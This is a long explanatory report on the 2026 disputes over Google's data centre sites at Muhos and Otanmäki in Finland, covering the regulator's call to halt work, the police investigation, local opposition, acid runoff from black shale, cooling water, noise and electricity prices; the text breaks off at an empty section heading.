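The agency issued a *kehotus* (a call or exhortation) rather than an order for Google to stop, according to its press release of 6 October, Lupa- ja valvontavirasto (2026). The *kehotus*, issued under section 32 of the EIA Act, gave Tuike until 14 October to respond and say whether it intended to comply. If Tuike refused, the agency would consider starting administrative coercion, the procedure by which an authority can compel a company to obey the law, if necessary under threat of a fine. The agency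 said it preferred that the company correct the situation voluntarily.

Finnish reports that the agency "urged" Google to stop are therefore accurate, but Futurism, The Break—Down and InternetUA wrongly say that it "ordered" the halt. Fortune's *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers* (Hong, 2026) came closer, saying that Finland had "told" the company to halt.

In practice the difference was small, because Google announced the same afternoon that it would comply (Koskela 2026, *LVV*, Kaleva). It said that it understood the concern and had acted in good faith. The difference matters more legally, because Google stopped without conceding that it had broken the law, and the agency did not have to defend its view in court.

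The call covers all work that significantly changes the environment: felling trees, stripping topsoil, digging, quarrying, crushing rock, moving earth, ditching, and building site roads and storage areas. Tuike had to stop this work immediately, and by 23 October at the latest. The halt lasts until the assessments are complete. Tuike can still plan, take measurements, study the soil and do other minor work that is easy to undo.

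The call and a later threat of a fine are both ways to make a company stop, and neither would punish Google for the trees it has already felled. In *Google raivasi suojelualuetta jo vuonna 2020* (Lilja, 2026), Mari Annala of the regional conservation association worried that companies can bypass environmental studies without sanctions. The marchers' demand for heavy sanctions addresses the same problem.

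### The apology and what Google knew

Google's account of the felling changed. On 17 September it denied any breach of the law. Later that month Tuike told the agency that it had studied the matter carefully before starting and found its approach entirely legal. Helsingin Sanomat described this answer as very general. On 6 October Google said it had acted in good faith.

Antti Järvinen, Google's country manager, apologised on 13 October, the day after the protest outside the company's Helsinki office. He had given hardly any interviews about the felling until then. According to Demokraatti's *Mediat* (2026), he admitted to Yle, Helsingin Sanomat and MTV that Google had made mistakes at both sites. He told Yle that he was very sorry about the situation and wanted to apologise for it. He told MTV that the company had made its decisions according to its best understanding of the law, and that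 it alone was responsible.

Järvinen apologised for mistakes but did not admit to knowingly breaking the law. The most serious question in the case is whether Google did so, and the evidence is different before and after the agency answered in May.

Google's actions before May may have been an honest mistake, since it had legal arguments, even if they were weak. But the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation (Suomen luonnonsuojeluliitto) writes in *Googlen datakeskussotkujen pyykkiä pestään vielä pitkään* (2026) that the company had identified the permits and statements it needed at the start of the projects and then did not follow the process. The association is a party to the dispute, so its reading is not neutral. The timing of Tuike's letter also counts against the company, because Tuike asked on 30 April whether it could skip the assessment for felling that had been going on since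 March. Asking suggests that it was unsure of its position, in which case it should have asked before the felling started.

After May, a mistake is much harder to believe, because Tuike had asked the responsible authority, received a clear answer, and carried on felling for about three more months. It could have disputed the answer, but there is no sign that it did so before continuing. When Helsingin Sanomat asked Myllyoja whether Tuike had gone ahead without an EIA despite the agency's answer, she said it rather looked that way.

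Documents that STT obtained suggest a motive. *Muhoksen kunta tiesi, että datakeskustyömaa oli vaikeuksissa hulevesien kanssa jo elokuussa* (Uusitalo, 2026) reports that people at Google worried that following the authorities' guidance could delay the project. Any developer would worry about that, so it does not prove that Google chose to break the law to save time, but it makes the claim of simple misunderstanding less convincing.

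Bister's statement that Google knew the law and felled the trees anyway is therefore well supported from May onwards. For March and April, the letters show only that Google had good reason to doubt its position.

Annala recalls that Google cleared protected land at Hamina in 2020 and called it an accident caused by unclear zoning maps. One earlier case does not show a pattern, but it gave Google reason to be careful with Finnish planning rules.

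### The police investigation

The Oulu police began to look at Muhos before the agency asked them to. On 7 October Kaleva's *IL* (2026) relayed a report by the tabloid Iltalehti that the police had opened a preliminary inquiry, in which they decide whether there is reason to suspect a crime. A week later they had two requests for an investigation (Kemppainen 2026, *Oulun poliisille on tehty kaksi tutkintapyyntöä Googlen Muhos-hankkeesta*). By 23 October they had three, at least one of which concerned the Water Act (Koskela 2026, *Googlen Muhos-hankkeesta nyt kolme tutkintapyyntöä, joista ainakin yksi koskee vesilain rikkomista*). The agency had announced its own request about a day earlier.

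On 29 October the police announced a pre-trial investigation, which means that they suspect a crime. By then they had received five requests to investigate, which they are handling as one case of suspected environmental degradation (*ympäristön turmeleminen*). They expect the investigation to take a long time because of its scale and aim to finish it during 2027. A prosecutor then decides whether to bring charges.

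The police are investigating only Muhos, and most headlines overstate how much the investigation concerns trees. The police say their preliminary information points to unclear and inadequate ditching and water management at the site. Some of the five requests may also concern the felling, and the police could widen the case. But they could find that Tuike damaged the water and still not decide whether it needed an EIA before felling. If they dropped the case, that would not establish that the felling complied with the EIA law.

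What Google knew will matter here too, because the offence requires intent or gross negligence. An email of 12 August is more relevant than the letters about the EIA, which do not show what the company knew about runoff. In the email, Kimmo Hinno, the municipal manager of Muhos, told the municipality's technical director, Mikko Kari, that people from Google's site had been in touch because heavy rain was causing them trouble with runoff. Hinno thought it was probably the municipality's job to lead the water safely away. The email shows that both Google and Muhos knew of the problem weeks before the public did. It also counts slightly in Google's favour, because the company reported the trouble to the municipality.

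### Where the cases stood in early December

Bare, freshly ditched ground like that at Muhos keeps shedding water after work halts, and controlling the water involves digging, which the agency had asked Tuike to stop. In October the agency therefore asked the company to explain by 5 November what maintenance, safety and environmental protection work the sites needed. It had already reviewed Tuike's ditching notice and was not satisfied that the proposed methods would control the effects on nearby waters.

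The answer was due two days before the marches. Kaleva's *LVV* (2026) reported that on 24 November the agency concluded that Tuike could carry out the necessary water management at Muhos. This suggests that the company had by then proposed measures the agency could accept, or that the agency had come to think it riskier to leave the ground as it was. All other construction at Muhos remains on hold until the EIA is complete.

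In October the agency expected Tuike to finish its assessment reports for both sites during 2026. The public then comments on the reports and the agency issues its conclusion, so work is unlikely to resume before 2027, the first of the two years that Google's investment plan covers.

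## Which other Finnish projects do residents oppose?

Finns opposed several other data centres in 2026, in some cases before the news about Muhos. People near Ii, in the north, object to a Meta project. Activists in the south-east are fighting both a power line and the data centres they blame for it, and local politicians at Pyhäjoki turned a developer away. These disputes are mostly in smaller places, where the worries are more specific and a handful of local politicians may have the decisive vote, while the 7 November marchers mostly gathered in large cities and made national demands.

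### Traffic at Ii

Valoa Networks, a Meta subsidiary, plans a data centre at Herva in Ii, a coastal municipality north of Oulu. Kari (2026) spoke in July to people in the Yli-Olhava area for *Iin datakeskushanke herättää pelkoa hankealueella*. They fear the data centre will ruin the peace of their surroundings and reduce the value of their homes. One resident said their life's dreams had crumbled completely.

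Auvo Anisimaa, who lives on a gravel road called Kärppäsuontie, worries most about traffic, which could grow from 30 vehicles a day to 1,700. The road leads to the site and will carry both lorries and commuters if the project goes ahead. The buildings themselves might hardly affect the household, because the site is about six kilometres away.

Finished data centres employ few people for their size, so much of this traffic would probably end when construction does. But a large site can take years to build, so this may not reassure people on the road.

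The residents also criticised how the municipality had informed them about the project, and the municipal manager defended its approach. Both sides may have a point. Few residents read official notices, so a municipality can publish every notice the law requires and still leave people feeling they heard too late.

### The protests along the Harjulinja

Activists called protests in four towns against both data centres and the Harjulinja, a 550-kilometre power line that Fingrid plans to build from Koria, in Kouvola, to Pyhäjärvi. According to *Datakeskuksia vastaan osoitetaan mieltä Harjulinjan reitillä* (Liesmäki, 2026), people were to gather on Saturday 29 August, Finnish Nature Day, at three places in Kouvola and at a data centre building site in Mikkeli. Protests at data centres or their building sites in Lahti and Lappeenranta were to follow on Monday 31 August.

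The activists argue that data centres, the rock quarries that supply their construction and the huge transmission lines destroy nature and raise the price of electricity. Their strongest point is that a data centre affects the landscape beyond its own site. A cleared strip 40 metres wide, which is fairly typical for a large transmission line, would cover 2,200 hectares along the whole route, about four times the area Google felled at Muhos and Otanmäki together. Less forest would be lost where the line crosses fields or runs beside an existing line.

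It is less clear how far data centres are to blame for the line. Fingrid would need new lines even if nobody built another data centre, because it has to carry wind power from the north and west to consumers in the south. But a large new data centre adds to the need, and the people who live along the route may get nothing in return. The farming newspaper Maaseudun Tulevaisuus, which published Liesmäki's report, has complained in an editorial that the provinces are getting "power-line wildernesses" while the electricity goes to southern Finland.

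Pekka Väisänen, who chairs the association Järvi-Suomen puolesta ("For Lake Finland"), described the protesters as the first to swim against the current in a completely unanimous society, and wondered whether people would dare to come. Society was not quite unanimous, since people at Ii had already spoken out, but he was right that organised protest was new. The first of these protests was planned for ten weeks before the November march in Helsinki.

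Some of the protests also came late because the protesters chose building sites. By the time construction starts, a developer already has its zoning and building permit, and opponents have few ways left to stop the project.

### The project that Pyhäjoki turned down

The municipal board of Pyhäjoki, a coastal municipality of about 3,000 people south-west of Oulu, stopped a data centre project at a much earlier stage. On 28 September, it voted 5–2 not to draw up the two zoning plans that the company Enetron Park needed (Myllykoski, 2026, *Pyhäjoki torppasi Enetron Parkin datakeskuksen*).

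Eija Flink of the Left Alliance proposed the rejection, and Kaisa Salmivuori-Väänänen of the National Coalition Party seconded it. Salmivuori-Väänänen's support is more surprising, because the National Coalition is Orpo's party and has worked hard to attract data centres. In Finnish municipalities, a board member usually makes such a proposal when the municipal manager has recommended the opposite. If that happened here, it would explain why the company said it was surprised as well as disappointed.

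Jarmo Keto of Enetron Park said the company would study the decision and talk to the municipality, but that Pyhäjoki now looked very unlikely to get the data centre. The municipal manager, Matti Soronen, also thought the decision would probably end the matter.

Pyhäjoki already had two other data centre projects under way, so the vote on Enetron Park's was not a rejection of data centres in general. A municipality with two projects in prospect has less to gain from a third. The vote also came eleven days after STT published the allegation of illegal felling at Muhos, which may have made the board more cautious.

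The refusal was effective because it came at the zoning stage. A developer in Finland can ask a municipality for a zoning plan but cannot demand one, so the board was free to reject the project. Once a plan is in force, the municipality generally has to grant a building permit to a project that fits the plan and meets the other legal requirements, even if residents oppose it.

However, a local refusal does little to limit the industry, because Enetron Park can take its idea to another municipality and leave the national total unchanged. This supports the marchers' demand for national coordination, but the refusal also shows that a municipality can say no without a national freeze.

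### What a zoning decision commits a municipality to

The same issue came up in Tervola, a small municipality in southern Lapland. The day after the vote in Pyhäjoki, Lapin Kansa published *Avoin kirje Tervolan päättäjille* (2026), an open letter to the municipality's decision-makers about a data centre and openness. Six days later the newspaper printed another opinion piece, *Kaavoituspäätös ei tarkoita datakeskuksen hyväksymistä* (2026), whose title means "A planning decision does not mean approving the data centre".

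That is true in law, because a project still needs permits and a grid connection after zoning. But most of these later decisions are about whether the project meets the rules or whether the grid has room for it. Zoning is the main stage when elected politicians can consider whether they want a data centre at all. Residents who accept a zoning plan because they think the real decision comes later may miss their best chance to influence the outcome.

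Opponents can still appeal to an administrative court, as they did against the zoning plans for Google's sites at Muhos and Kajaani. The court examines only whether a decision was lawful, so an appeal is more useful to people who have found a legal error than to those who simply do not want a data centre nearby.

Neighbours can appeal against an environmental permit decision, but so can the company that applied for the permit. Vaasa Administrative Court hears these appeals for the whole country. In June 2026 it ruled on one about Microsoft's permit in Espoo, next to Helsinki, according to Vaasan hallinto-oikeus' *Vaasan hallinto-oikeuden päätös ympäristönsuojelulain mukaisessa valitusasiassa* (2026). The German hosting company Hetzner appealed against the Licensing and Supervision Agency's decision of 20 May on the environmental permit for its data centre in Tuusula, north of Helsinki, according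 to a notice from Vaasan hallinto-oikeus (2026). Hetzner presumably appealed because it did not get everything it had applied for.

A developer plans a data centre in the north-western corner of Järvenpää, close to the border with Tuusula. Tuusula's *Resident survey on the impact of the planned data centre in Järvenpää* (2026) invited people in Tuusula to answer an anonymous online survey for the EIA, open until 12 April, about the effects on living conditions and quality of life. Such surveys are a normal part of an assessment and do not mean that people oppose the project. But they may be the main way for Tuusula's residents to be heard, because Järvenpää decides on the zoning and they cannot vote in Järvenpää's elections.

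### Places that want a data centre

Vaasa, a city on the west coast, has been much more welcoming to Microsoft. For *Näin Vaasan valtuutetut ajattelevat Microsoftin datakeskuksesta*, Kuikka (2026) emailed every city councillor to ask whether they supported the company's planned data centre and whether they wanted the council to deal with it. Support was overwhelming, but many councillors complained that they had too little information.

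If councillors lack information about the project, their support may rest mostly on the general idea of a large investment by Microsoft, and it could weaken once they learn the details. Kuikka's second question also suggests that the full council might not get a say.

Google is planning another data centre at Vaala, between Muhos and Kajaani. Pekki (2026), in *Vaalalaisten usko Googlen datakeskukseen ei kaadu Muhoksen synkkiin uutisiin*, asked residents about it in October, after the agency had called on the company to stop work at its two other sites. The residents still believed in the project. One comment was "let's not start making the same mistakes". There was still time to avoid them because felling had not begun.

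Vaala's residents had more reason than most Finns to distrust Google, but the news from Muhos did not turn the ones Pekki met against the data centre. They seem to have blamed the way Google built at Muhos more than data centres themselves. The newspaper's interviews can't show how common this view is in Vaala, though, and people in a small municipality may not want to tell a reporter that they dislike a popular project.

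Vaasa and Vaala do not yet show whether local support lasts once building starts. Construction is further along at Microsoft's sites west of Helsinki. Microsoft uses its *Vihti datacenter project updates* to notify neighbours about practical matters. It rerouted passenger cars going to the site from 1 December 2025, and promised not to do work requiring a noise permit on the Christmas and New Year public holidays. In its *Kirkkonummi datacenter project updates*, it invites local families to a summer event at the building site.

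These are Microsoft's own pages, so they are unlikely to mention opposition, and an invitation to a party does not show that the neighbours agreed to the project. The pages do show that traffic and construction noise are real enough problems for Microsoft to manage, which makes the fears at Ii more plausible.

### What the objections have in common

The most common complaint is a lack of information. It came up in Ii and Vaasa, and openness was a theme of the letter in Tervola. In Vaasa, politicians who mostly support the project raised it, so a municipality cannot dismiss it as a complaint that only opponents make.

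These cases give little direct evidence for the narrower charge of secrecy before a land sale. Such secrecy would not be surprising, though, because a municipality competing for an investment has a reason to keep the talks quiet. If it keeps them quiet until it has committed itself, residents lose the chance to persuade it to refuse, as Pyhäjoki's board did.

Closeness to homes matters too, but traffic and power lines can also affect people who live kilometres from the building. The Anisimaas live six kilometres from the site at Ii and could still have 1,700 vehicles a day on their road. At Jokela, in Tuusula, a developer plans two data centre buildings with 96 MW of computing power, about two kilometres from the centre of the village. They would need a new power line of around six kilometres to a substation in the next municipality, Nurmijärvi, and some of the people along it may live far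 from the data centre.

Forest loss is central to the Harjulinja protests but seems less important in the other disputes, and none of them is mainly about farmland. The difference from Muhos is partly in scale, as the whole Jokela site covers 16.8 hectares, about 5% of the area that Google cleared at Muhos.

Doubt about who will use the data centres has the least support as a cause of opposition, although residents often have good reason for it. Developers tend to set up local companies with uninformative names. According to Lupa- ja valvontavirasto's *Yhteysviranomaisen lausunto ympäristövaikutusten arviointiohjelmasta* (2026), the company behind the Jokela project is Jokelan Vihreä Maa ("Jokela's Green Land"), which belongs to QTS. QTS is an American company that builds data centres and rents them out, so residents who know the owner still don't know whose computers will be inside. The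 developer at Forssa, in southern Finland, has a similarly uninformative name, Pikku-Muolaan Kehitys, according to Lupa- ja valvontavirasto's *Perusteltu päätelmä* (2026).

But there is little sign that naming the user would settle these disputes. Laihela's municipal manager wanted a data centre without knowing who would run it, and the residents near Ii opposed theirs even though they knew Meta was behind it.

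## What is known about water pollution and noise from the Finnish sites?

Apart from tree felling, the best-documented harm from the new Finnish sites is water pollution at Muhos. Muddy water has run off Google's building site there since at least August 2026, and the company's own monitoring shows signs of acidification. Both come from the earthworks. The effects of cooling water have so far only been predicted, and the fear of noise from finished data centres is based mostly on experience abroad.

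### Who raised these concerns?

A Hungarian article by Czinkóczi (2026) covers the marches in both Dublin and Finland, and its one-line summary mentions worries about water pollution and noise. The body of the article attributes both worries to the Dublin marchers. It reports that the Finnish marchers complained instead about the pace of new projects and the rules lagging behind.

Finns raised both concerns, but mostly at times and places other than the marches. Noise came up at Muhos a year earlier, when Tuike published its EIA programme. The regional authority collected the comments in a statement of November 2025, shortly before Lupa- ja valvontavirasto (the Licensing and Supervision Agency) took over its EIA work. Only three people sent written opinions. One objected to permanent noise from the station that would pump cooling water from the Oulujoki, the river beside the site. Another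 worried about how the intake pipe would affect the winter ice.

Antti Jakonen, an activist from Muhos, has documented the muddy water, and public bodies had warned in 2025 about acid runoff. A Russian report on the Helsinki rally of 6 December lists constant noise and heavy water use among the complaints.

| Concern | Who raised it in Finland | Evidence by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
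| Muddy runoff at Muhos | Local activist, the agency | Observed since August |
| Acid and metals at Muhos | Public bodies, in 2025 | Signs of acidification in the company's monitoring |
| Cooling water from the Oulujoki | Power company, fisheries authority, local people | Predictions, with the EIA unfinished |
| Noise from the pumping station | One written opinion on the EIA programme | A fear, based on the distance to homes |
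| Noise from finished data centres | Protesters in December | Mostly inferred from other countries |

### How the building work muddied the water

A forest holds back a lot of water. The treetops catch part of the rain, which then evaporates, and the roots take up more. After felling, nearly all the rain reaches the ground. Where builders have also stripped the topsoil, the water runs over bare earth and picks up particles. Ditches make this worse. Water that would have seeped through the soil for weeks can reach a river within hours, and it erodes the sides of the ditch on its way. If 30 millimetres of rain falls on the 330 hectares Tuike cleared at Muhos, that amounts to 99,000 cubic metres of water.

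The particles cloud the water and settle on the gravel where salmon and trout spawn. They also carry nutrients that feed algae.

The Licensing and Supervision Agency heard in August that water full of sediment was draining from the site into the Oulujoki, Demokraatti reported. According to Demokraatti's *STT* (2026), the agency's officials went to a site meeting on 28 August to find out what was going on and asked for a written explanation. Tuike replied on 2 September that it had started diverting water in August, but gave no exact date.

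A developer has to notify the authorities at least 60 days before it starts digging ditches. Koskela (2026) reports in *LVV on tehnyt poliisille tutkintapyynnön Googlen Muhoksen datakeskushankkeesta* that Tuike filed its notice only in September. The notice covered about nine kilometres of new ditches, most of which Tuike had already dug. If the work began in August, a notice on time would have reached the authorities around June, and they could have asked for better protection before the heavy rain.

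The muddy water kept flowing after Google halted construction in October. *Googlen datakeskustyömaa Muhoksella on pysäytetty, mutta savivesi valuu yhä oululaisten käyttöveteen* (Helaakoski, 2026) describes Jakonen climbing into a ditch and filling a bottle with water the colour of weak cocoa. Humus normally stains water brown in Finnish forests, but the water should not be cloudy.

Mikko Kari, the technical director of Muhos, told STT that people were making a terrible fuss about brown water in one ditch. He later wrote that the municipality had trusted the developer to plan the work properly, and that its own people had visited the site once they heard of the problem.

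Responsibility for the runoff is also divided between the owner of the property where the water collects, who normally has to deal with it, and the municipality, which organises drainage in areas with a detailed zoning plan. The plan for the site is not yet in force because of the appeals. According to Kari, nobody has built the drainage system in the plan, so Tuike cleared the ground before the permanent drainage existed.

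### Black shale and acid

The agency attributes the acidification to black shale (*mustaliuske*), a dark rock formed from ancient mud and rich in carbon and sulphur. The site lies in an area affected by a deposit of it. The agency says the ditching, along with other digging and drainage, let air reach the sulphur.

The sulphur in black shale is mostly in iron sulphides such as pyrite. These minerals do little harm below the water table, where there is hardly any oxygen. Ditches lower the water table, and digging brings material to the surface. Pyrite then reacts with oxygen and water to form rust-coloured iron hydroxide and sulphuric acid:

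4 FeS₂ + 15 O₂ + 14 H₂O → 4 Fe(OH)₃ + 8 H₂SO₄

One kilogram of pyrite can produce about 1.6 kilograms of sulphuric acid. The acid dissolves metals from the surrounding soil and rock, and the next rain washes both into the ditches. Aluminium is especially dangerous to fish because it damages their gills. Some black shale also contains a lot of nickel and zinc. The Terrafame mine at Sotkamo, east of Kajaani, extracts both metals from this kind of rock. Only samples from the site can show how much metal the shale at Muhos contains.

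Acid sulphate soils, a well-known problem along the Finnish coast, cause the same reaction. They are old seabed sediments that rose above sea level as the land lifted after the ice age. The Geological Survey of Finland told the regional authority in 2025 that the Muhos site was close to the area where these soils occur. But the soil on the site is mainly sandy till, the mixed material that glaciers leave behind. The survey warned that this till could contain sulphur from the shale, in which case even shallow digging that stops short of the bedrock could release acid.

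Tuike had these warnings about four months before it started felling. The Geological Survey wanted the black shale mapped in more detail before any digging or quarrying. The environmental office for the Oulu region called the programme deficient on this point. It cited a Geological Survey map showing a belt of black shale crossing the site from north-west to south-east, and said that geological and geochemical studies were essential. It also wanted the developer to treat the shale like acid sulphate soil, and said that piling up sulphur-rich rock requires an environmental permit.

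The acidification was therefore a foreseeable risk, which may matter to the police investigation. Björn Klöve, professor of water engineering at the University of Oulu, said of runoff in general that developers can identify the risks before they start earthworks, and that a project as large as the one at Muhos needs particular care (Aitoaho, 2026, *Datakeskuksen työmaa samensi Muhoksen vedet*).

It is less clear how bad the acidification is. Tuike itself supplied the monitoring results that showed the changes, which makes them more credible, since the company had no reason to exaggerate them. But Koskela's report gives no pH values or metal concentrations. Forest streams are often naturally acidic and tend to become more so after heavy rain. High sulphate and metal levels would be stronger evidence that the shale is the cause than a fall in pH alone, especially if a nearby stream that receives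 no water from the site did not have them.

### The agency's assessment of the water plan

In its ditching notice, Tuike proposed to lime the soil and filter the water through dams of crushed limestone. The agency concluded in October that these measures alone would not prevent acidic, metal-rich runoff. Janne Kärkkäinen, who heads its water environment unit, said the available information did not show with sufficient certainty that the methods could prevent and control the effects on waters.

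This is a reasonable objection, because limestone neutralises acid but does not stop the pyrite from producing more. Each kilogram of pyrite takes about 1.7 kilograms of pure limestone to neutralise, so calculating how much the site needs requires knowing how much sulphur the digging has exposed. Iron hydroxide also coats the limestone over time and makes it less effective. Keeping the sulphides wet or covered deals with the cause of the acid.

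The agency demanded a detailed plan by 5 November and said it could threaten a fine if none arrived. It also said the project needed a permit under the Water Act. On the day of the deadline, Rahko (2026) reported in *Google sai lisäaikaa Muhoksen vesienhallintaselvityksen toimittamiseen* that Tuike had received more time.

The agency allowed the water management on 24 November because it found the measures in Tuike's plan specific enough to prevent pollution. The measures may work less well in practice. Their first hard test will probably come in the spring of 2027, when several months of snow melt within a few weeks. Sulphides already exposed to air can keep releasing acid for years.

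### Is Oulu's drinking water safe?

Oulu, a city of more than 200,000 people downstream of Muhos, takes its drinking water from the Oulujoki. On 13 October Kaleva published Helaakoski's report under a headline about water from Google's site ending up in Oulu residents' glasses. Two days later, in Lilja (2026), *"Juomavedessä ei todellakaan ole vikaa", puhahtaa Oulun Veden johtaja*, the director of the city's water utility insisted that there was nothing wrong with the drinking water.

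Both reports can be right, because the river dilutes the runoff heavily and the waterworks then treats the water. If about 350 millimetres of water runs off the 330 cleared hectares each year, the runoff averages 0.04 cubic metres per second. The Oulujoki carries roughly 250 cubic metres per second, more than 6,000 times as much. Even if all 99,000 cubic metres from a 30-millimetre rainfall on the cleared land reached the river within a day, it would be less than half a percent of the river's average daily flow. The utility's director has an interest in reassuring customers, but this much dilution makes the reassurance plausible.

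Dilution does not help the ditches and small streams near the site. Anne Tolvanen of the Natural Resources Institute told Lilja that the effects were local but that Google had to take corrective measures at once, and she called for dams. Klöve also thinks that the water's route and the kind of waters that receive it matter more than the mud itself.

Kari's remark about brown water in one ditch is therefore only partly right. The damage is probably limited to a small area, but the water's colour is a poor guide to how serious it is. Acidic water with a lot of dissolved aluminium can kill fish, yet it is often unusually clear because the metal makes particles clump together and sink.

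### Cooling water

A finished data centre affects water in a different way from a building site. Google's existing centre at Hamina uses seawater for cooling. At Muhos the company has not settled on a method, and the EIA compares two:

- Cooling towers supplied with water from the Oulujoki.
- Air cooling, with chillers to help when the air is not cold enough.

The first option would take about 20 million cubic metres of river water a year, according to the regional council of North Ostrobothnia. That is roughly what 450,000 Finns use at home, but only 0.63 cubic metres per second, or about 0.25% of the river's average flow. The fisheries authority did not consider the intake large, but said that pumping could add to the hydropower plants' effects on the river.

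Much of this water would not return to the river. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating some of the water, and each cubic metre evaporated carries away about 0.68 megawatt-hours. The regional branch of the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation estimated from the EIA programme that the centre would draw 1,000 to 1,300 MW. Removing 1,000 MW by evaporation alone would take about 13 million cubic metres a year and leave 7 million to flow back. The association's estimate is about twice the size of the largest project on Jukka Manner's June list, so the centre may evaporate less and return more.

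Tuike has not yet given a return temperature, but it was to model how the warm water would spread and include maps in its assessment report. A rough calculation suggests that the river as a whole would hardly warm up. If 7 million cubic metres a year returned 20 degrees warmer than the river, the river's average temperature would rise by about 0.02 degrees once the water had fully mixed. But the water near the outlet would be much warmer, and the effect would be larger whenever the hydropower plants held back the flow.

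Fortum, which runs hydropower plants on the Oulujoki, asked for a thorough study of these effects. It said the intake would affect all seven plants on the main river and, in dry summers, the level of the lake Oulujärvi upstream. Warm water could also change the ice cover and the formation of frazil, loose ice crystals that can clog a power plant's intakes. A fish farm at the Montta power plant raises salmon and trout to restock the river and the sea off Oulu, and it already has trouble keeping fish alive as the river warms.

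Fortum called air cooling the best option for the environment, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer it, because it generates less electricity when water evaporates before reaching its turbines. Still, its concerns about fish and ice overlap with those of the fisheries authority, which complained that the EIA programme did not assess how the project would affect fish. The regional authority also criticised Tuike for not explaining its planned location for the intake and outlet, and asked it to look at alternatives where possible.

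The permit authority for northern Finland wanted to know whether fog from the cooling towers would reach homes or recreation areas, and whether it could carry microbes. Warm water in badly maintained towers can breed *Legionella*, the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease, though disinfection normally keeps it under control.

Air cooling would avoid most of these problems, but it would use more electricity and probably make more noise. The person who objected to the pumping station asked Google to drop water cooling or move the intake. Dropping water cooling would remove the pumps from the riverbank but add fans and chillers to the main site.

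### Where the noise comes from

Fans and chillers are the main source of noise at a finished data centre, because they run day and night. They often make a steady hum, which people can find more annoying than traffic noise at the same volume. The hum's low frequencies pass through walls more easily than high ones.

Backup generators are much louder but seldom run. Operators have to test them regularly, usually a few at a time and in the daytime. Large data centres have so many that Finnish law treats the generators as a power plant. The Muhos project needs an environmental impact assessment under the rule for plants that burn at least 300 MW of fuel. At 40% efficiency, that much fuel produces 120 MW of electricity, the output of 40 engines of 3 MW each.

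Finland has guideline values for average outdoor noise, which the government set in 1992:

| Area | Day (7–22) | Night (22–7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing housing | 55 dB | 50 dB |
| New housing | 55 dB | 45 dB |
| Holiday homes | 45 dB | 40 dB |

Authorities add 5 dB to the result if the noise is tonal, such as a hum or whine, or if it comes in sharp bangs. A data centre that hums can therefore exceed the guideline at a lower reading than a road would.

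Averages can hide short periods of loud noise. If a generator test produces 65 dB at a house for one hour and the level is 45 dB for the other 14 hours of the day, the average is about 54 dB. That is just within the guideline, but anyone in the garden during the test would have to raise their voice. The Licensing and Supervision Agency seems aware of this. According to *Yhteysviranomaisen lausunnon huomiointi*, an appendix to a Finnish data centre's EIA report, the agency asked for noise modelling to cover more than the average day and night levels during normal operation.

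### How far the noise carries

Sound from a small source spreads out over a larger and larger area, so its level falls by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. If the level is L₁ at distance r₁, the level at distance r₂ is:

L₂ = L₁ − 20 log₁₀(r₂ / r₁)

According to the written opinion, two permanent homes and six holiday homes stand 150 to 200 metres from the Muhos pumping station, on the north bank, while Tuike's programme showed the nearest sensitive places south of the river. For illustration, we assume that the station produces 70 dB at 10 metres. We made up this figure, and a well-insulated building could be far quieter.

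| Distance | Level |
| --- | --- |
| 10 m | 70 dB |
| 20 m | 64 dB |
| 40 m | 58 dB |
| 80 m | 52 dB |
| 160 m | 46 dB |
| 200 m | 44 dB |

Night-time noise at the permanent homes would be within their 50 dB guideline, unless the pumps hummed and the extra 5 dB took the nearest home over it. Noise at the holiday homes would exceed their 40 dB guideline whether or not the pumps hummed. The sound would cross open water, which absorbs very little of it, whereas soft ground and vegetation would absorb some. The objection is reasonable enough that Tuike should model the noise at these homes.

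The data centre itself would be a much larger source of noise. A hundred identical machines are 20 dB louder than one. If each produced 70 dB at 10 metres, together they would produce about 50 dB at one kilometre and 40 dB at just over three. These figures are closer to a worst case, because barriers, terrain and the air would reduce the noise. They suggest that a badly designed centre could disturb people a kilometre or two away. At Ii, where a worried household lives six kilometres from Meta's planned site, lorries are a much more likely source of noise than fans.

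Nobody can yet measure the noise of a finished centre at Muhos or Otanmäki. Finland's existing centres could provide measurements, but most are too small to show what a site many times their size would sound like.

The remaining evidence comes from abroad, mainly from the American reports that Bister mentioned. The reports about noise are relevant to Finland because fans are as loud there as in the United States, but some of the worst American cases involve gas turbines that power the data centre on site. A Finnish centre connected to the national grid would not need to run its generators around the clock. The reports about water are less relevant because many concern hot, dry places where data centres compete with residents for drinking water.

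People near some Finnish sites already live with construction noise. At Vihti, west of Helsinki, Microsoft published a timetable for noisy work from January 2025. It allowed rock drilling from 7 am to 9 pm on weekdays, and blasting and rock breaking from 8 am to 6 pm. Lorries could be loaded and driven from 6 am to 10 pm, starting an hour before the night period in the noise guidelines ends. The timetable gives permitted hours, not measured noise levels, and Microsoft said that most of the noisy work would finish before 6 pm. But the groundwork had started in September 2024, and contractors were still hauling away blasted rock in summer 2025.

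## Would the planned data centres raise electricity bills?

The planned data centres would probably raise Finnish electricity bills, but by much less than the most alarming estimates. The increase depends on how many of them open and how quickly new power stations follow. The effect would be worst in cold, windless weeks, when Finland already has barely enough electricity.

### Where the claims come from

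In August, before the protest campaign began, *Datakeskuksia yritetään suitsia uusin keinoin, jottei sähkön hinta pomppaisi* (Rämö, 2026) described fears that the data centre boom would raise electricity prices. The campaign organiser Sakari Bister told The Break—Down that ordinary Finns will notice it in their bills if developers carry out projects as fast as they announce them. He did not estimate the increase.

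Bister gave no source for his claim that data centres could triple Finland's energy use. He presumably meant electricity, because Finland's total energy use, which includes fuel for vehicles and heating, is about four times its electricity use.

The tripling may come from long-range scenarios that Fingrid drew up in 2025. Even in the more moderate ones, yearly electricity use grows to between 1.5 and 2 times today's level, and another, "Sähköä dataksi" ("Electricity into data"), assumes very many data centres. If so, the claim leaves out that Fingrid was exploring possible futures, not adding up real projects, and that the growth includes new industry as well as data centres.

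The claim of a 40% rise in power bills from a single site appears in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google hit with criminal probe over unapproved AI data center deforestation*, an American article of 30 October. It is probably a garbled version of an estimate of electricity consumption that Fingrid gave in August. According to InternetUA, which relayed a report by Yle, Fingrid estimated that consumption could grow by almost 40% in five years if developers completed all the planned projects, which included electric boilers as well as data centres. Tuuri (2026), in *Huolestuttava tieto Suomen sähkönkulutuksesta*, also gave the 40% as growth in consumption.

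### How much electricity would they use?

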